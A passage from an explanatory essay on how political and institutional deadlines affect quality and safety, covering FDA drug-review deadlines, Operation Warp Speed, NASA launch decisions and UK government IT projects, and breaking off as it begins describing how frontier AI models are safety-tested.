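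The Justice Department can be used to test whether expiring budgets cause the rush, because it has special authority to move unused money into a fund for the next year's IT spending. In the last week of the fiscal year, it spent 3.4 percent of its IT money and 9.3 percent of its other contract money. Other agencies, which can't carry IT money over, had a surge in IT spending as well. After comparing both kinds of spending at Justice and elsewhere, Liebman and Mahoney estimated that the exception cut the last week's share of IT spending by 9.5 percentage points. This difference shows that the expiry date causes at least much of the rush.

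Its year-end IT projects also showed no drop in quality, but there were few of them, and the economists warn against relying on that result. The evidence comes from only one department, which asked for the exception and may manage its IT unusually well.

A carryover encourages agencies to save only if Congress doesn't subtract the saved money from their next budget. Liebman and Mahoney calculate that, under this condition, full rollover could raise the value of this spending by up to 13 percent. They find that even a short grace period would deliver almost three-quarters of that gain, because agencies could skip the worst purchases of the last week.

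## Measured effects of deadlines on quality and safety

Agencies spend money less well in the last week of September, just before the fiscal year ends, but Congress lets funds expire because it would otherwise have less control over them. Other deadlines involve a similar trade-off. Defenders and critics of deadlines mostly disagree about what a team would do with more time.

### What people do with extra time

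One argument for a hard deadline is that people easily put things off. The British historian C. Northcote Parkinson wrote in 1955 that work expands to fill the time available. Officials also rarely face consequences for deciding slowly. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, point out that agencies make policy by delaying decisions as well as by making them. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained less about the drugs it rejected than about how long it took to approve others. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, a six-month delay results in 500 deaths that the drug would have prevented, but nobody can identify which patients it would have saved.

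A fixed date also gives managers a reason to refuse new requirements, as CMS did before HealthCare.gov's second enrollment period. Contractors who depend on each other's work can plan around the same day. A date can protect a budget too, as it did when Webb told Congress that a cut would prevent the Apollo landing.

One argument against deadlines is that people notice a missed date at once, while the harm from a bad decision may take years to appear. Carpenter and colleagues describe an agency that is certain to lose funding quickly if it is late, but whose reputation will suffer slowly, if at all, from a poor decision. Its officials therefore have good reason to hurry, and they give up time they would have used to look for more information or consult other people.

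Neither argument applies to a deadline that leaves more time than the work needs. Carpenter and colleagues imagine a dean who forbids professors to spend more than 30 minutes on a term paper. Professors who take 15 minutes are unaffected, but those who take an hour have to change how they work. Whether this harms students depends on what those professors were doing in the second half hour.

To measure how deadlines affect quality and safety, researchers need many decisions of the same kind, some made under deadline pressure, and a record of how each turned out. Drug approvals nearly meet these conditions.

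### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. In return, the agency had to finish 90% of reviews on time. The deadline was six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement over existing treatments. For other drugs it was 12 months, shortened to 10 after 1997. If the FDA missed its target, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Its drug center had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005.

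Reviewers responded to the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues used data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month it remained under review. Under the new law, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a priority drug in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the rate had fallen by a factor of almost twelve. Before the law, the approval rate was unusually low in the sixth month. For standard drugs, the rate peaked in month 12 under the first deadline and in month 10 after the deadline moved, so the deadline almost certainly caused the peak.

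Harm to patients is much harder to show. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published the first study of the question in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared new drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved near their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the company for safety reasons, 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and 3.3 times the odds of having a dosage form discontinued by the maker. The ranges around these estimates were very wide, from 1.3 to 27.8 for withdrawals, because few drugs leave the market for safety reasons.

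The FDA objected within a day. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency said it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug center, said the differences between the two sets of data were not small. He added that the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that the FDA often turns down an application the first time and sets a new deadline when the company resubmits it. A drug approved in month 16, just before its second deadline, would count as a near-deadline approval if time is measured from the resubmission, but not from the first submission.

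With so few withdrawals, such choices matter a lot. Suppose that companies withdraw 6 of 100 near-deadline drugs and 2 of 200 others (invented figures):

odds ratio = (6/94) / (2/198) ≈ 6.3

If correcting the dates of two of those six drugs moved them to the other group, the ratio would fall to (4/94) / (4/198), or about 2.1, and most of the effect would disappear.

The 2012 paper repeated the safety analysis on 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, adjusting for the disease, the year of submission, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. Drugs approved near the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. If 5 percent of other drugs got such a warning, about 15 percent of near-deadline drugs would. Discontinued dosage forms increased by a factor of 1.54, but that difference could be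 due to chance. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the damage happens at the end of a review, when officials settle the label and decide how to manage the drug's risks.

FDA researchers also disputed this finding. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that the paper had left out obvious alternative explanations and used data with clear errors. After cleaning the data and adding controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, then used the FDA's internal records on small-molecule drugs submitted from November 1997. Drugs approved with a boxed warning or under priority review had more safety problems later, but the other easily quantified factors generally did not predict them. The researchers concluded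 that reviewers might not be able to foresee these problems. That would mean extra review time is useless, but the conclusion rests only on what reviewers recorded in a countable form, which leaves out any questions a hurried reviewer never asked.

A separate team, Downing and colleagues, followed 222 drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. About a third had a safety problem in that time, and 23.6 percent were approved near the deadline, Healio (2017) reported. Near-deadline approvals had later safety problems at about 1.9 times the rate of other approvals. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, so speed alone can't be the cause. Easy cases probably go through quickly and hard ones take all the time available, which would also explain some of the near-deadline effect.

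FDA staff know their own data best but have an interest in defending their reviews. Carpenter's team published the largest effects, which depend on a handful of withdrawals. Downing's estimate falls between the two and comes from neither side. Drugs approved just before a deadline probably do run into more problems, perhaps twice as many, but nobody has established how much of the difference comes from haste and how much from drugs that are harder to review.

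The FDA can also meet its deadline by declining to approve an application, which sends the work back to the company, but a president who has promised a launch by July 4 can meet that date only by launching.

### The December rush

Drug approvals cluster around dates that have nothing to do with how hard a drug is to review. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.6 percent of their approvals in December, compared with the 8.3 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose at the end of every month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

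Cohen and colleagues think that officials simply like to finish pending work before a break. No regulator in the study had a formal target that ended in December. The FDA reports its output by fiscal year, so a rush to meet a quota would come in September.

Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The American estimate is significant only at the weakest conventional level, while the European estimate is statistically stronger. The effect remained after adjusting for the size of the American market, which matters because drugs taken by more people attract more reports. December drugs were no more novel than others, and there is no sign in the submission dates that companies timed their applications for December.

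Cohen and colleagues also made a rough estimate of the deaths involved:

77 December drugs × 1,200 reports each × 20 percent ≈ 18,500 extra reports a year

About 7.6 percent of American reports involve a death, which gives roughly 1,400 deaths a year. This estimate is uncertain because a report records only a suspicion that a drug caused harm, and the calculation assumes that hurried review caused all the extra reports. It also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, so Cohen and colleagues don't claim that the rush leaves the public worse off. They argue only that a regulator who is too strict should relax all year, since there is no good reason to relax only in December.

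This is the closest measured parallel to an anniversary or holiday target. Officials on three continents hurry to meet the date, even though missing it carries no penalty and the date provides no information about the drug. One might expect a date announced by a president to have a stronger effect.

### Programmers under pressure

Most political deadlines fall on people who are still building a product, unlike drug reviewers, who judge a finished one. Of these people, programmers are the best studied. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review of 102 papers, reports that in most of the high-quality studies, people under time pressure produced more work, but its quality fell.

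Both sides of the argument can cite that result, and which side is right depends on how long repairs take. A team under pressure might finish in eight months instead of ten but leave 50 extra defects. If the whole team can fix 12 defects a week, repairs take about one month, and the project still finishes a month sooner than it would have without the pressure. If each defect takes three times as long to fix, repairs take about three months, and the project finishes a month later. The review also found that most models of cost and process assume that a compressed schedule raises the total hours. Short experiments may miss this increase because they end before the repairs begin.

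Time pressure in these studies usually came from underestimated costs, so better estimates would have prevented it. With a political deadline, a better estimate helps only if the person who chose the date is willing to consider it.

There is little direct evidence from real projects. The survey *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) found that most of the software papers it collected did not focus on time pressure. Nan and Harter did study it, in 2009, using projects at a large international technology firm. They expected a U-shaped curve, in which moderate pressure shortens the work and heavy pressure lengthens it again.

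Nan and Harter found a U-shaped effect for budget pressure, meaning a budget below the team's own estimate. They did not find one for schedule pressure, although people sometimes cite the study as if they had. They suspected that client involvement in the work had cancelled out the benefit of tight schedules. That fits HealthCare.gov, where the client kept changing its mind. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and their data came from a single company.

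Robert Austin's 2001 model examines why programmers take shortcuts. The programmers in the model care about quality but fear for their careers if they miss a deadline. The usual remedy is to add slack to the estimate, but Austin showed that this doesn't always work.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a programmer feels 5 points of guilt for taking a shortcut. Being late causes her 10 points of embarrassment multiplied by the share of colleagues who finish on time, because lateness is more embarrassing when it is rare. If the deadline is comfortable and 90 percent of people meet it, being late causes 9 points of embarrassment, so the few who fall behind cut corners. If it is so tight that only 30 percent can meet it, being late causes 3 points and nobody cuts corners. Managers can therefore protect quality by giving everybody ample time or by setting dates so aggressive that missing one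 is no disgrace, while a deadline with a little slack can be the worst choice.

NASA came close to setting an aggressive deadline with its internal 1967 target for Apollo, which it could miss without public embarrassment. Missing a publicly promised date is a disgrace no matter how many teams are late, so the only protection is to schedule enough time.

### The NHS and the next general election

In 2002 the British government set out to give every patient in England an electronic record that hospitals and family doctors could share, through a project called the National Programme for IT. Prime Minister Tony Blair discussed it at a Downing Street seminar that February. Sir John Pattison, the official in charge, later recalled telling Blair it would take three years. Blair suggested two, and they settled on two years and nine months.

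*Computer Weekly*, a trade publication, reported in 2008 from government papers that Blair had wanted visible results before the next general election. The official timetable is consistent with that, since the first main phase was to run from April 2003 to December 2005 and an election was due by the middle of 2006. But Blair called the election for May 2005, seven months before the phase was due to end, and the bargaining had taken only three months off Pattison's figure of three years, which was already far too short. The election may well have made ministers impatient, but it explains little of the error in the timetable.

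Officials quickly signed the main contracts, worth about £6 billion, by early 2004. In June 2006 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, praised the speed of the purchasing, though the shared clinical record was already about two years late. In May 2011 the auditors concluded that the £2.7 billion spent so far on detailed care records had not been value for money, and that they had no grounds for confidence that the £4.3 billion still to come would be. That September, the government announced that it would dismantle the program. Some parts worked, including a digital X-ray storage system that reached hospitals across the country by the end of 2007.

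The haste did its damage at the start, when ministers committed billions before hospitals had agreed on what they needed. They then had to renegotiate long contracts as suppliers fell behind or left. HealthCare.gov launched unfinished on a fixed day, but the dates for the hospital records system slipped repeatedly, and nobody forced an unfinished version on every hospital at once. More time at the start might not have saved the program, since hospitals already used many different systems and a single central design suited few of them. But it would have given officials a chance to find that out before they signed.

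### The main cases compared

| Case | Time allowed | Schedule reserve | Money | Who could move the date | If it failed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Eight and a half years | About two years | Ample | The president | Deaths | Landed on time, after a fire that killed three |
| Challenger | Weeks between launches | Almost none | Too little for the flight rate | Senior NASA managers | Deaths | Seven killed |
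| Missile defense | About two years | None apparent | Large, with overruns | The president | Expensive refits, or a missed warhead | Interceptors in place in 2004, first hit by the deployed type in 2006 |
| NHS records | Under three years for the first phase | None apparent | Large | Ministers | Costly contracts to unwind | Years late, then dismantled |
| HealthCare.gov | Two years from the main contract | None left by testing | Rose from $464 million to $824 million | The department, for October | Repairs within months | Failed at launch, then recovered |
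| Artemis landing in 2024 | Five years | Negative, since NASA had planned for 2028 | A quarter of the 2021 lander request | The president | Deaths, if flown unready | NASA dropped the date in 2021 |
| Test reactors | 13 months | Little | Private | The president | Small risk at zero power | Four critical by July 4, one of them outside a national laboratory |

Only Apollo had all three of a distant date, real reserve and plenty of money. In every case somebody could have moved the date, so having that power explains less than one might expect. At NASA in 1986 the people who had it did not hear the objection, and elsewhere they mostly decided that a delay would do too much political damage.

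The harm from a missed test also depends on whether anyone can repair the resulting failure. The same chance of failure can be tolerable for a website, which engineers can fix after launch, but indefensible for a rocket with a crew.

Seven cases can't show which of these factors matters most, since they differ in too many ways at once. They are also a biased sample, because reporters favor failures tied to a politician's promise. Suppose that 100 programs have political deadlines and 100 don't, and that 20 in each group fail, so the deadlines have no effect on the failure rate. If 18 of the failures with political deadlines become famous and only 6 of the others do, three-quarters of the famous failures will have had political deadlines.

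The bias can also favor successes. People remember Apollo, but few could name a program that quietly missed a president's target, or any of the statutory deadlines that agencies have missed. People overlook some successes too. Engineers around the world repaired computers before January 1, 2000, a date that nobody could move, and many people concluded from the lack of disasters that the work had been unnecessary. Twelve European countries put euro notes and coins into circulation on January 1, 2002, as planned, but the changeover is rarely discussed as a scheduling success.

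A fair test of how deadlines affect quality and safety would track every program from the day a leader announces its date until it ends, including programs that attract little attention. The drug studies come closest because the FDA keeps a record of every drug it approves, but researchers using nearly the same records disagreed about the effects.

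## Keeping go/no-go decisions apart from the political calendar

Governments have to decide who judges whether a system is ready, even though researchers still disagree about how much harm deadlines do. One safeguard is to write down what evidence will show that a system is ready before the results arrive. The FDA did this for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, when President Trump wanted a vaccine before the November 3 election and told supporters that one might come "before a special date".

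### Risking money instead of test time

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defense departments. Its goal was to deliver 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021, two months after the presidential election.

Warp Speed saved time mainly by overlapping steps that normally run in sequence. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), companies combined or overlapped phases of their clinical trials and began large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running. In some cases the government carried the financial risk, so taxpayers would have paid for unusable doses if a vaccine failed. Gary Disbrow, a senior official on the program, said in BNN Bloomberg's *Covid-19 Vaccine Push Lacks a Key Ingredient* that waiting for the final trial results would have delayed the start of manufacturing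 by six to eight months.

Producing vaccine doses before the trials had finished was concurrency, as in missile defense. But the military put unproven interceptors into silos and counted them as a defense, whereas the vaccine doses stayed in storage until the FDA had seen the trial results. A failed trial would have wasted money without exposing the public to a bad vaccine. Overlapping the trial phases gave researchers less time to learn from one phase before starting the next, though all the companies still gathered early safety data from a small group before they began their large trials.

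Warp Speed also backed six vaccine candidates that used several mechanisms. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of success (an invented figure), the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88 percent. Because the candidates differed, independence was more plausible for them than for dozens of interceptors of the same design.

The government had committed about $13 billion to Warp Speed by the end of 2020. A month later companies had released 63.7 million vaccine doses, far short of the production goal, but the program did not weaken the trials to meet it.

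### Two months of follow-up

In June 2020 the FDA announced that it would consider an emergency use authorization, temporary permission to use an unapproved product, for a vaccine that was at least 50 percent effective. Over the summer it also told manufacturers to watch for side effects for a median of two months after the last dose, which means that at least half the participants had to be two months past that dose.

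Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine center, explained the choice in a talk reported by Mezher (2020), in *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*. The serious reactions that worried the agency, such as the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome, tend to appear within six weeks to two months. The FDA also likes to have safety data on at least 3,000 people. If a side effect strikes one person in 1,000, the chance of seeing no case among 3,000 is

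0.999^3000 ≈ 5 percent

A clean result would therefore mean that a side effect that common was unlikely, but it would provide almost no evidence about one that affects one person in 100,000. Marks said that monitoring would have to continue after the rollout.

The requirement for a median of two months' follow-up after the final dose meant that Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech would not have enough data until after the election. They began enrolling volunteers on July 27, and their vaccine needed two doses three weeks apart. The first volunteer could not be two months past the second dose until mid-October, and the median volunteer would get there about a month later.

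The FDA sent its formal guidance to the health department and the White House for approval in September. According to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, officials including Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, objected to the 60-day requirement. On September 23 Trump called the guidance "a political move" that the White House might not approve. On October 6, after two weeks without an answer, the FDA put the same requirement in an appendix to briefing papers for its outside advisers. It warned the White House but did not ask permission. Meadows called later that day to say the formal guidance was approved.

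The panel was led by Democrats and relied heavily on an interview with Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner at the time, who had reason to describe himself as firm. Two administration officials disputed his account in GBH's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020), saying that nobody had blocked the guidance and that it had simply gone through review. But text messages from the time and Trump's own public remarks support Hahn's version.

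The White House had the power to stop the guidance, but by September doing so would have achieved little. A weaker standard would have been useful only if a company had been willing to apply under it. Manufacturers already knew what the FDA wanted, and nine of them had publicly promised to apply only after a large trial had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective.

The FDA had set no comparable threshold for convalescent plasma, a treatment made from the blood of recovered patients. Officials at the National Institutes of Health thought the evidence was too thin, and Trump accused the FDA of stalling. The agency authorized plasma on August 23, the day before the Republican convention, and Commissioner Stephen Hahn apologized for overstating its benefits. But the same month, the FDA refused to bring back its authorization of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted,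 so it could sometimes resist political pressure without a published threshold.

### Results after the election

The schedule of the Pfizer trial depended on infections instead of dates. An outside committee would look at the data after 32, 62, 92 and 120 participants had caught Covid, with a final analysis at 164. With equal groups,

efficacy = 1 − (cases among the vaccinated / cases in the placebo group)

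The early analyses had stricter standards because results based on few cases can be misleading. At 32 cases, the vaccine needed an efficacy of at least 76.9 percent, which meant no more than six cases among the vaccinated and the other 26 in the placebo group. At 120 cases, it needed only 58.8 percent, or 35 cases among the vaccinated to 85 in the placebo group.

The FDA had urged the companies to skip the look at 32 cases, and in October, with infections rising fast, they agreed. While they waited for approval of the change, they stored volunteers' nasal swabs without testing them, because confirming 32 cases would have obliged them to report under the old rules. The FDA approved the change on election day. The committee met on November 8, when the trial had 94 cases, and the next day Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) announced the first evidence that the vaccine worked.

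Trump accused the companies and the FDA of holding back the news. *Science* found no evidence of a political motive that November, and both companies denied one. The accusation returned in 2025. According to Fierce Pharma's *House lawmakers probe claim Pfizer delayed COVID vaccine data* (2025), the drugmaker GSK told Congress that former Pfizer scientist Philip Dormitzer had said to a GSK employee that the timing "wasn't a coincidence". Dormitzer had earlier said that he and his colleagues did everything they could to reach the FDA as soon as possible. A letter from the House Judiciary Committee (2025) repeats a more specific allegation, that three senior Pfizer researchers helped decide to slow the testing deliberately. These are secondhand reports of Dormitzer's remarks and don't prove a deliberate delay.

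The untested swabs are still a weak point. The criteria were public, but the companies controlled how fast they confirmed cases, and they announced the change of plan only with the results. They would have been easier to believe if they had disclosed the change in October. An earlier result could have changed the news before the vote, but not the timing of the authorization. Pfizer's chief executive had said on October 16 that the two-month requirement kept the company from applying before the third week of November.

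Pfizer applied for U.S. authorization of its COVID-19 vaccine on November 20, 2020. Britain authorized the vaccine on December 2, and the FDA's advisers met on December 10. The next morning, Trump told FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn on Twitter to get the vaccines out. Press reports said White House chief of staff Mark Meadows had demanded Hahn's resignation if the FDA did not act by the end of the day. The FDA authorized the vaccine that night. Hahn had told Meadows the evening before that the agency would go ahead, so the threat probably sped up the authorization by less than a day.

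### Did the two-month rule cost lives?

Critics of the rule argue that waiting for rare side effects made no sense while thousands of people were dying every week. It can't have held up the application by much more than the 12 days between the committee's meeting and November 20, and some of that time went on other parts of the application. But 12 days matter in a bad winter. Suppose that the first doses go to a million nursing-home residents, that 4,000 of them are dying each week, and that the vaccine prevents 90 percent of those deaths. Starting 12 days sooner would save

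4,000 × (12 / 7) × 0.9 ≈ 6,200 lives

Ten serious reactions per million people would be trivial by comparison. The best defense of the rule is that it made people more willing to be vaccinated. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, FDA officials Krause and Gruber (2020) wrote that confidence would depend partly on the length of follow-up. Suppose 50 million older people are eligible and one in 100 of those who refuse later dies of Covid that the vaccine would have prevented. Each percentage-point drop in uptake would then mean 5,000 more deaths, so a drop of about 1.2 points would cancel the gain from starting early.

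Nobody knows how much a shorter wait would have reduced public confidence. Some people thought the FDA was too lenient. Sheldon Toubman, the consumer representative on its advisory panel, asked whether two months was "a little short", since the World Health Organization recommended three, RAPS reported. FDA slides record broad agreement among the advisers that evidence should not fall below the October standard. The rule looks reasonable given what officials knew, but the case for it depends on public trust at least as much as on side effects.

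### Engineers with no schedule to keep

The FDA reviewers who judged the vaccines did not run Warp Speed, but at NASA the managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule could also waive its technical requirements. After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers that would be responsible for the technical requirements and have the sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify launch readiness. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

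NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer in early 2005, then replaced the arrangement within about a year. In the newer version, engineering, safety and medical officials work alongside each program but report through their own chains of command. They can refuse to agree to a decision and appeal it as far as the NASA administrator. This is looser than the board wanted. Many of the officials are based at field centers that depend on the big programs for work, so they still have some interest in the schedule.

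NASA tested the arrangement on a real decision in June 2006, when its chief engineer and head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because engineers had not yet redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the orbiter, the crew could shelter on the space station until a rescue. He also argued that a delay would squeeze more flights into the years before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010 and so worsen schedule pressure later. The two officials kept their objections on record but did not appeal, because the crew could take refuge on the station.

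NASA told reporters about the disagreement before the flight. Bad weather prevented two launch attempts before Discovery launched on July 4, and it returned safely. One safe flight doesn't prove Griffin right, but unlike top officials in 1986, he knew what his engineers thought and took responsibility for overruling them.

Congress can protect a technical reviewer better than an agency can. In 1983 it created a Pentagon testing office whose director reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. Before a major weapon goes into full production, the director must report on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works. The Pentagon can buy the weapon anyway, but Congress will have the report. A defense secretary can still weaken the office by cutting its staff, as Pete Hegseth did in 2025 when he cut it by about half.

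### Protecting people who object

A technical authority can act only on problems it hears about. After Allan McDonald told investigators that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the Challenger launch, the company took away his responsibilities. Thiokol reinstated him and put him in charge of redesigning the joint after members of Congress threatened to keep it from winning NASA work, but few engineers could count on that kind of help.

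In 1987 NASA set up a confidential system for reporting hazards. NASA's project rules now also require anyone who disagrees with a decision to either support it anyway or file a formal dissent, which goes to the next level of management. A filed dissent is harder to forget than a remark in a meeting, and a manager who rejects it must attach their name to the rejection.

Aviation gives people a stronger incentive to report problems. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes to a system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. The FAA generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA removes the names, so the FAA learns about hazards but not who reported them.

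Confidential reporting channels work best for problems that build up over months, like the O-ring damage. A report would have been too slow on the night of January 27, 1986, when the decision took a few hours. In a launch meeting, it helps more to ask each engineer by name for a recommendation, because asking whether anyone disagrees makes silence count as consent. Managers can still ignore the answers, and outsiders may never find out unless somebody keeps a record.

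### Joint confidence levels

An objection on launch day comes very late, and NASA also tries to stop impossible dates much earlier. For its larger projects it calculates a *joint confidence level*, the probability that a project will meet both its budget and its date:

joint confidence = P(cost ≤ budget and finish ≤ committed date)

Analysts take the kind of simulation used to size schedule reserve, add costs and a list of risks, and calculate the share of runs that meet both the budget and the date. This joint figure is usually lower than the share that meets the budget or the share that meets the date. If each of those is 80 percent, the joint figure is 64 percent when the two are unrelated. In practice, late projects also tend to be expensive, which raises the figure toward 80.

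Since 2009 NASA has generally made its commitments at a 70 percent confidence level. A senior official can approve a lower level but has to justify it in writing, so anyone with access to the documents can see the exception.

A schedule simulation is only as good as its list of risks. In 2014 NASA committed, with 70 percent confidence, to having its new Moon rocket ready by November 2018, but the rocket first flew in November 2022. In 2015 it committed, with the same confidence, to a crewed flight of the Orion capsule by April 2023, but that flight took place in April 2026. If the estimates were sound and independent, both projects would miss their dates about 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Two projects are a small sample, but the simulations were probably too optimistic.

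Leaders can also ignore the result without formally overriding it. In January 2024 NASA announced a Moon landing for September 2026. Its commitment date for the lander, set at about the same time with 70 percent confidence, was February 2028. Comparing the two dates showed that the announced one was unlikely. Analysts could make this clearer by starting from the date a president wants and calculating the chance of meeting it. A leader who announced a date with, say, a 10 percent chance of being met would then have to explain why.

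### A window instead of a day

Programs can also be honest about uncertainty by announcing a range of dates. London's Crossrail, a new railway under the city, had promised for years to open in December 2018. Its managers admitted only that August that they would miss the date. In 2019 a new team announced a six-month window, from October 2020 to March 2021. It missed that window too, partly because the pandemic stopped work. In 2020 it announced a new window, the first half of 2022, and the line opened in May 2022.

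The first window was too narrow. This is a common problem, because planners who have just missed a date are under pressure to sound sure of the next one. People also tend to remember the start of a window and treat it as a promise. A minister can override a window by naming a day inside it, and few voters would notice the change.

The range of possible launch dates should narrow as the work advances. Crossrail waited to narrow its range until trial running, when trains operate on a full timetable without passengers. If a leader needs a ceremony, it is safer to hold it for a milestone the team has already reached.

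### Opening in stages

A staged launch starts with a few users, or with a less dangerous version of the task, and expands only if that goes well. It also usually keeps the old system running as a fallback, which HealthCare.gov lacked. How much a small first stage reveals depends on how common the faults are. If a fault affects a share *f* of users, then

chance that at least one of *n* users meets it = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

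A trial with 1,000 users has about a 99 percent chance of exposing a fault that hits one user in 200, but less than a 10 percent chance of exposing one that hits one in 10,000. Some faults also appear only under heavy use. A trial with 1,000 customers would have found many of HealthCare.gov's bugs, but it would not have shown what happened when 250,000 people arrived at once.

Britain introduced Universal Credit, which merged six welfare benefits into one, in stages. Ministers had wanted a national start in October 2013 and a complete changeover by 2017. After a critical review, the Department for Work and Pensions began in April 2013 with the simplest claims in one part of Greater Manchester. The changeover was still unfinished in 2025. Running the old and new benefits side by side for that long cost money, but the small start meant that a failure in the first year could not leave millions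 of people without an income.

Rolling out in stages did less to fix the design. Claimants waited about six weeks for their first payment, and many fell behind on rent. Members of Parliament asked the government to pause the rollout in 2017. It refused, but soon cut the wait to about five weeks. Staging protects people only if someone has decided beforehand what results would stop the next stage and has the authority to stop it. Ministers can override that person, but because the number of users is public, outsiders can at least see when an expansion goes ahead despite bad results.

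### A lawful way to postpone

Dividing a program into stages doesn't help much when a law requires the whole system by a fixed date. The law can include a procedure for granting delays, but the problem is to keep approval from becoming automatic. Automatic train braking in the United States is a good example.

In 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, Congress ordered railroads to install equipment that stops a train before certain kinds of crash. The deadline was the end of 2015. Most railroads were far from ready, and some warned that they would stop carrying passengers and dangerous chemicals once it passed. Congress postponed the deadline to the end of 2018. It also let the Transportation Department give individual railroads up to two more years, but only if they had installed all the equipment, obtained the radio frequencies and met several other conditions. The railroads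 finished in the last days of 2020.

The second extension was better designed than the first, because a railroad had to earn it with work that inspectors could check and could not get more time by threatening to shut down. Congress also named the official who could grant the extension and set a final limit.

Even a well-designed extension can lead to deaths. In December 2017 an Amtrak train in Washington State took a curve far too fast and derailed, killing three people. The original deadline would have required a working braking system on that line, but the system was not yet in operation. The train was making the first regular trip on a new route, so the operators had kept a launch date even though the safety system was late. A law that allows a delay should probably also restrict what can open during it.

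### Accountability for delay

The main objection to these safeguards is democratic. Voters can remove a president but not a chief engineer or a vaccine reviewer. Experts also have their own reason for caution, since approving a harmful product can lead to a congressional hearing, while deciding slowly rarely has consequences for them. The more independent they are, the harder it is for anyone to make them hurry.

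Politicians can also cause delays. In December 2011 the FDA was ready to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, overruled it, 11 months before a presidential election. Her decision was legal and public, and the FDA commissioner stated her disagreement in writing. In 2013 a federal judge reversed the decision and called it politically motivated. The court was able to review it because everyone could see who had decided what. Hahn was referring to the same power when he told the House panel it was "problematic" that a department could reverse the FDA's scientific decisions.

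Whether a system is ready depends partly on how much risk is acceptable. A rocket with a 2 percent chance of killing its crew may be ready for use in a war but not for a publicity flight. This complicates the usual proposal that elected leaders set the goal, provide the money and decide how much risk is acceptable, while experts judge how large the risk is. A leader can handle the problem by stating the acceptable risk in advance, as a number if possible, and leaving the experts to decide whether the system meets it. A leader who later wants to accept more risk can still do so, but has to change the stated limit in public.

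Slow experts need a deadline for an answer, with freedom to make that answer no, as the FDA's drug reviewers have.

Britain has a formal procedure for accepting risk openly. The top civil servant in a department must object if a minister's plan looks unlawful, improper, poor value or infeasible. The minister can go ahead by issuing a written order called a ministerial direction, which the government normally publishes. In May 2018 Jonathan Slater, the top civil servant at the education department, advised delaying T Levels, a new set of technical qualifications, from 2020 to 2021 because he doubted that the first courses would be ready to a consistently high standard. The minister, Damian Hinds, directed him to keep to 2020. The courses opened in September 2020 with about 1,300 students.

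Hinds was accountable for the date, and Slater could give an honest assessment but could not veto it. The procedure works only if auditors, members of Parliament and reporters can read the exchange. Secrecy prevents this kind of outside review. In 2002 the Missile Defense Agency began classifying details of the targets and decoys in its flight tests, so outside scientists could no longer judge how realistic the tests were. In a classified program, a leader could overrule the engineers and only a small group of cleared officials would ever know.

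## What safety testing of frontier AI consists of and how long it takes

Companies that build *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have adopted several of the same safeguards, including written criteria, outside reviewers and staged releases. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish rules about when they should hold a model back, and in 2026 both stopped or postponed work over safety concerns. But each company writes its own rules, and its executives decide whether a model has met them.

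Developers build a model in stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of writing and code. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts, which makes it better at work such as programming. Many of the newest models act as *agents*, which can run programs, use websites and work for hours without a person approving each step. Developers test models mostly through *evaluations*, structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards work.

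### What testers look for

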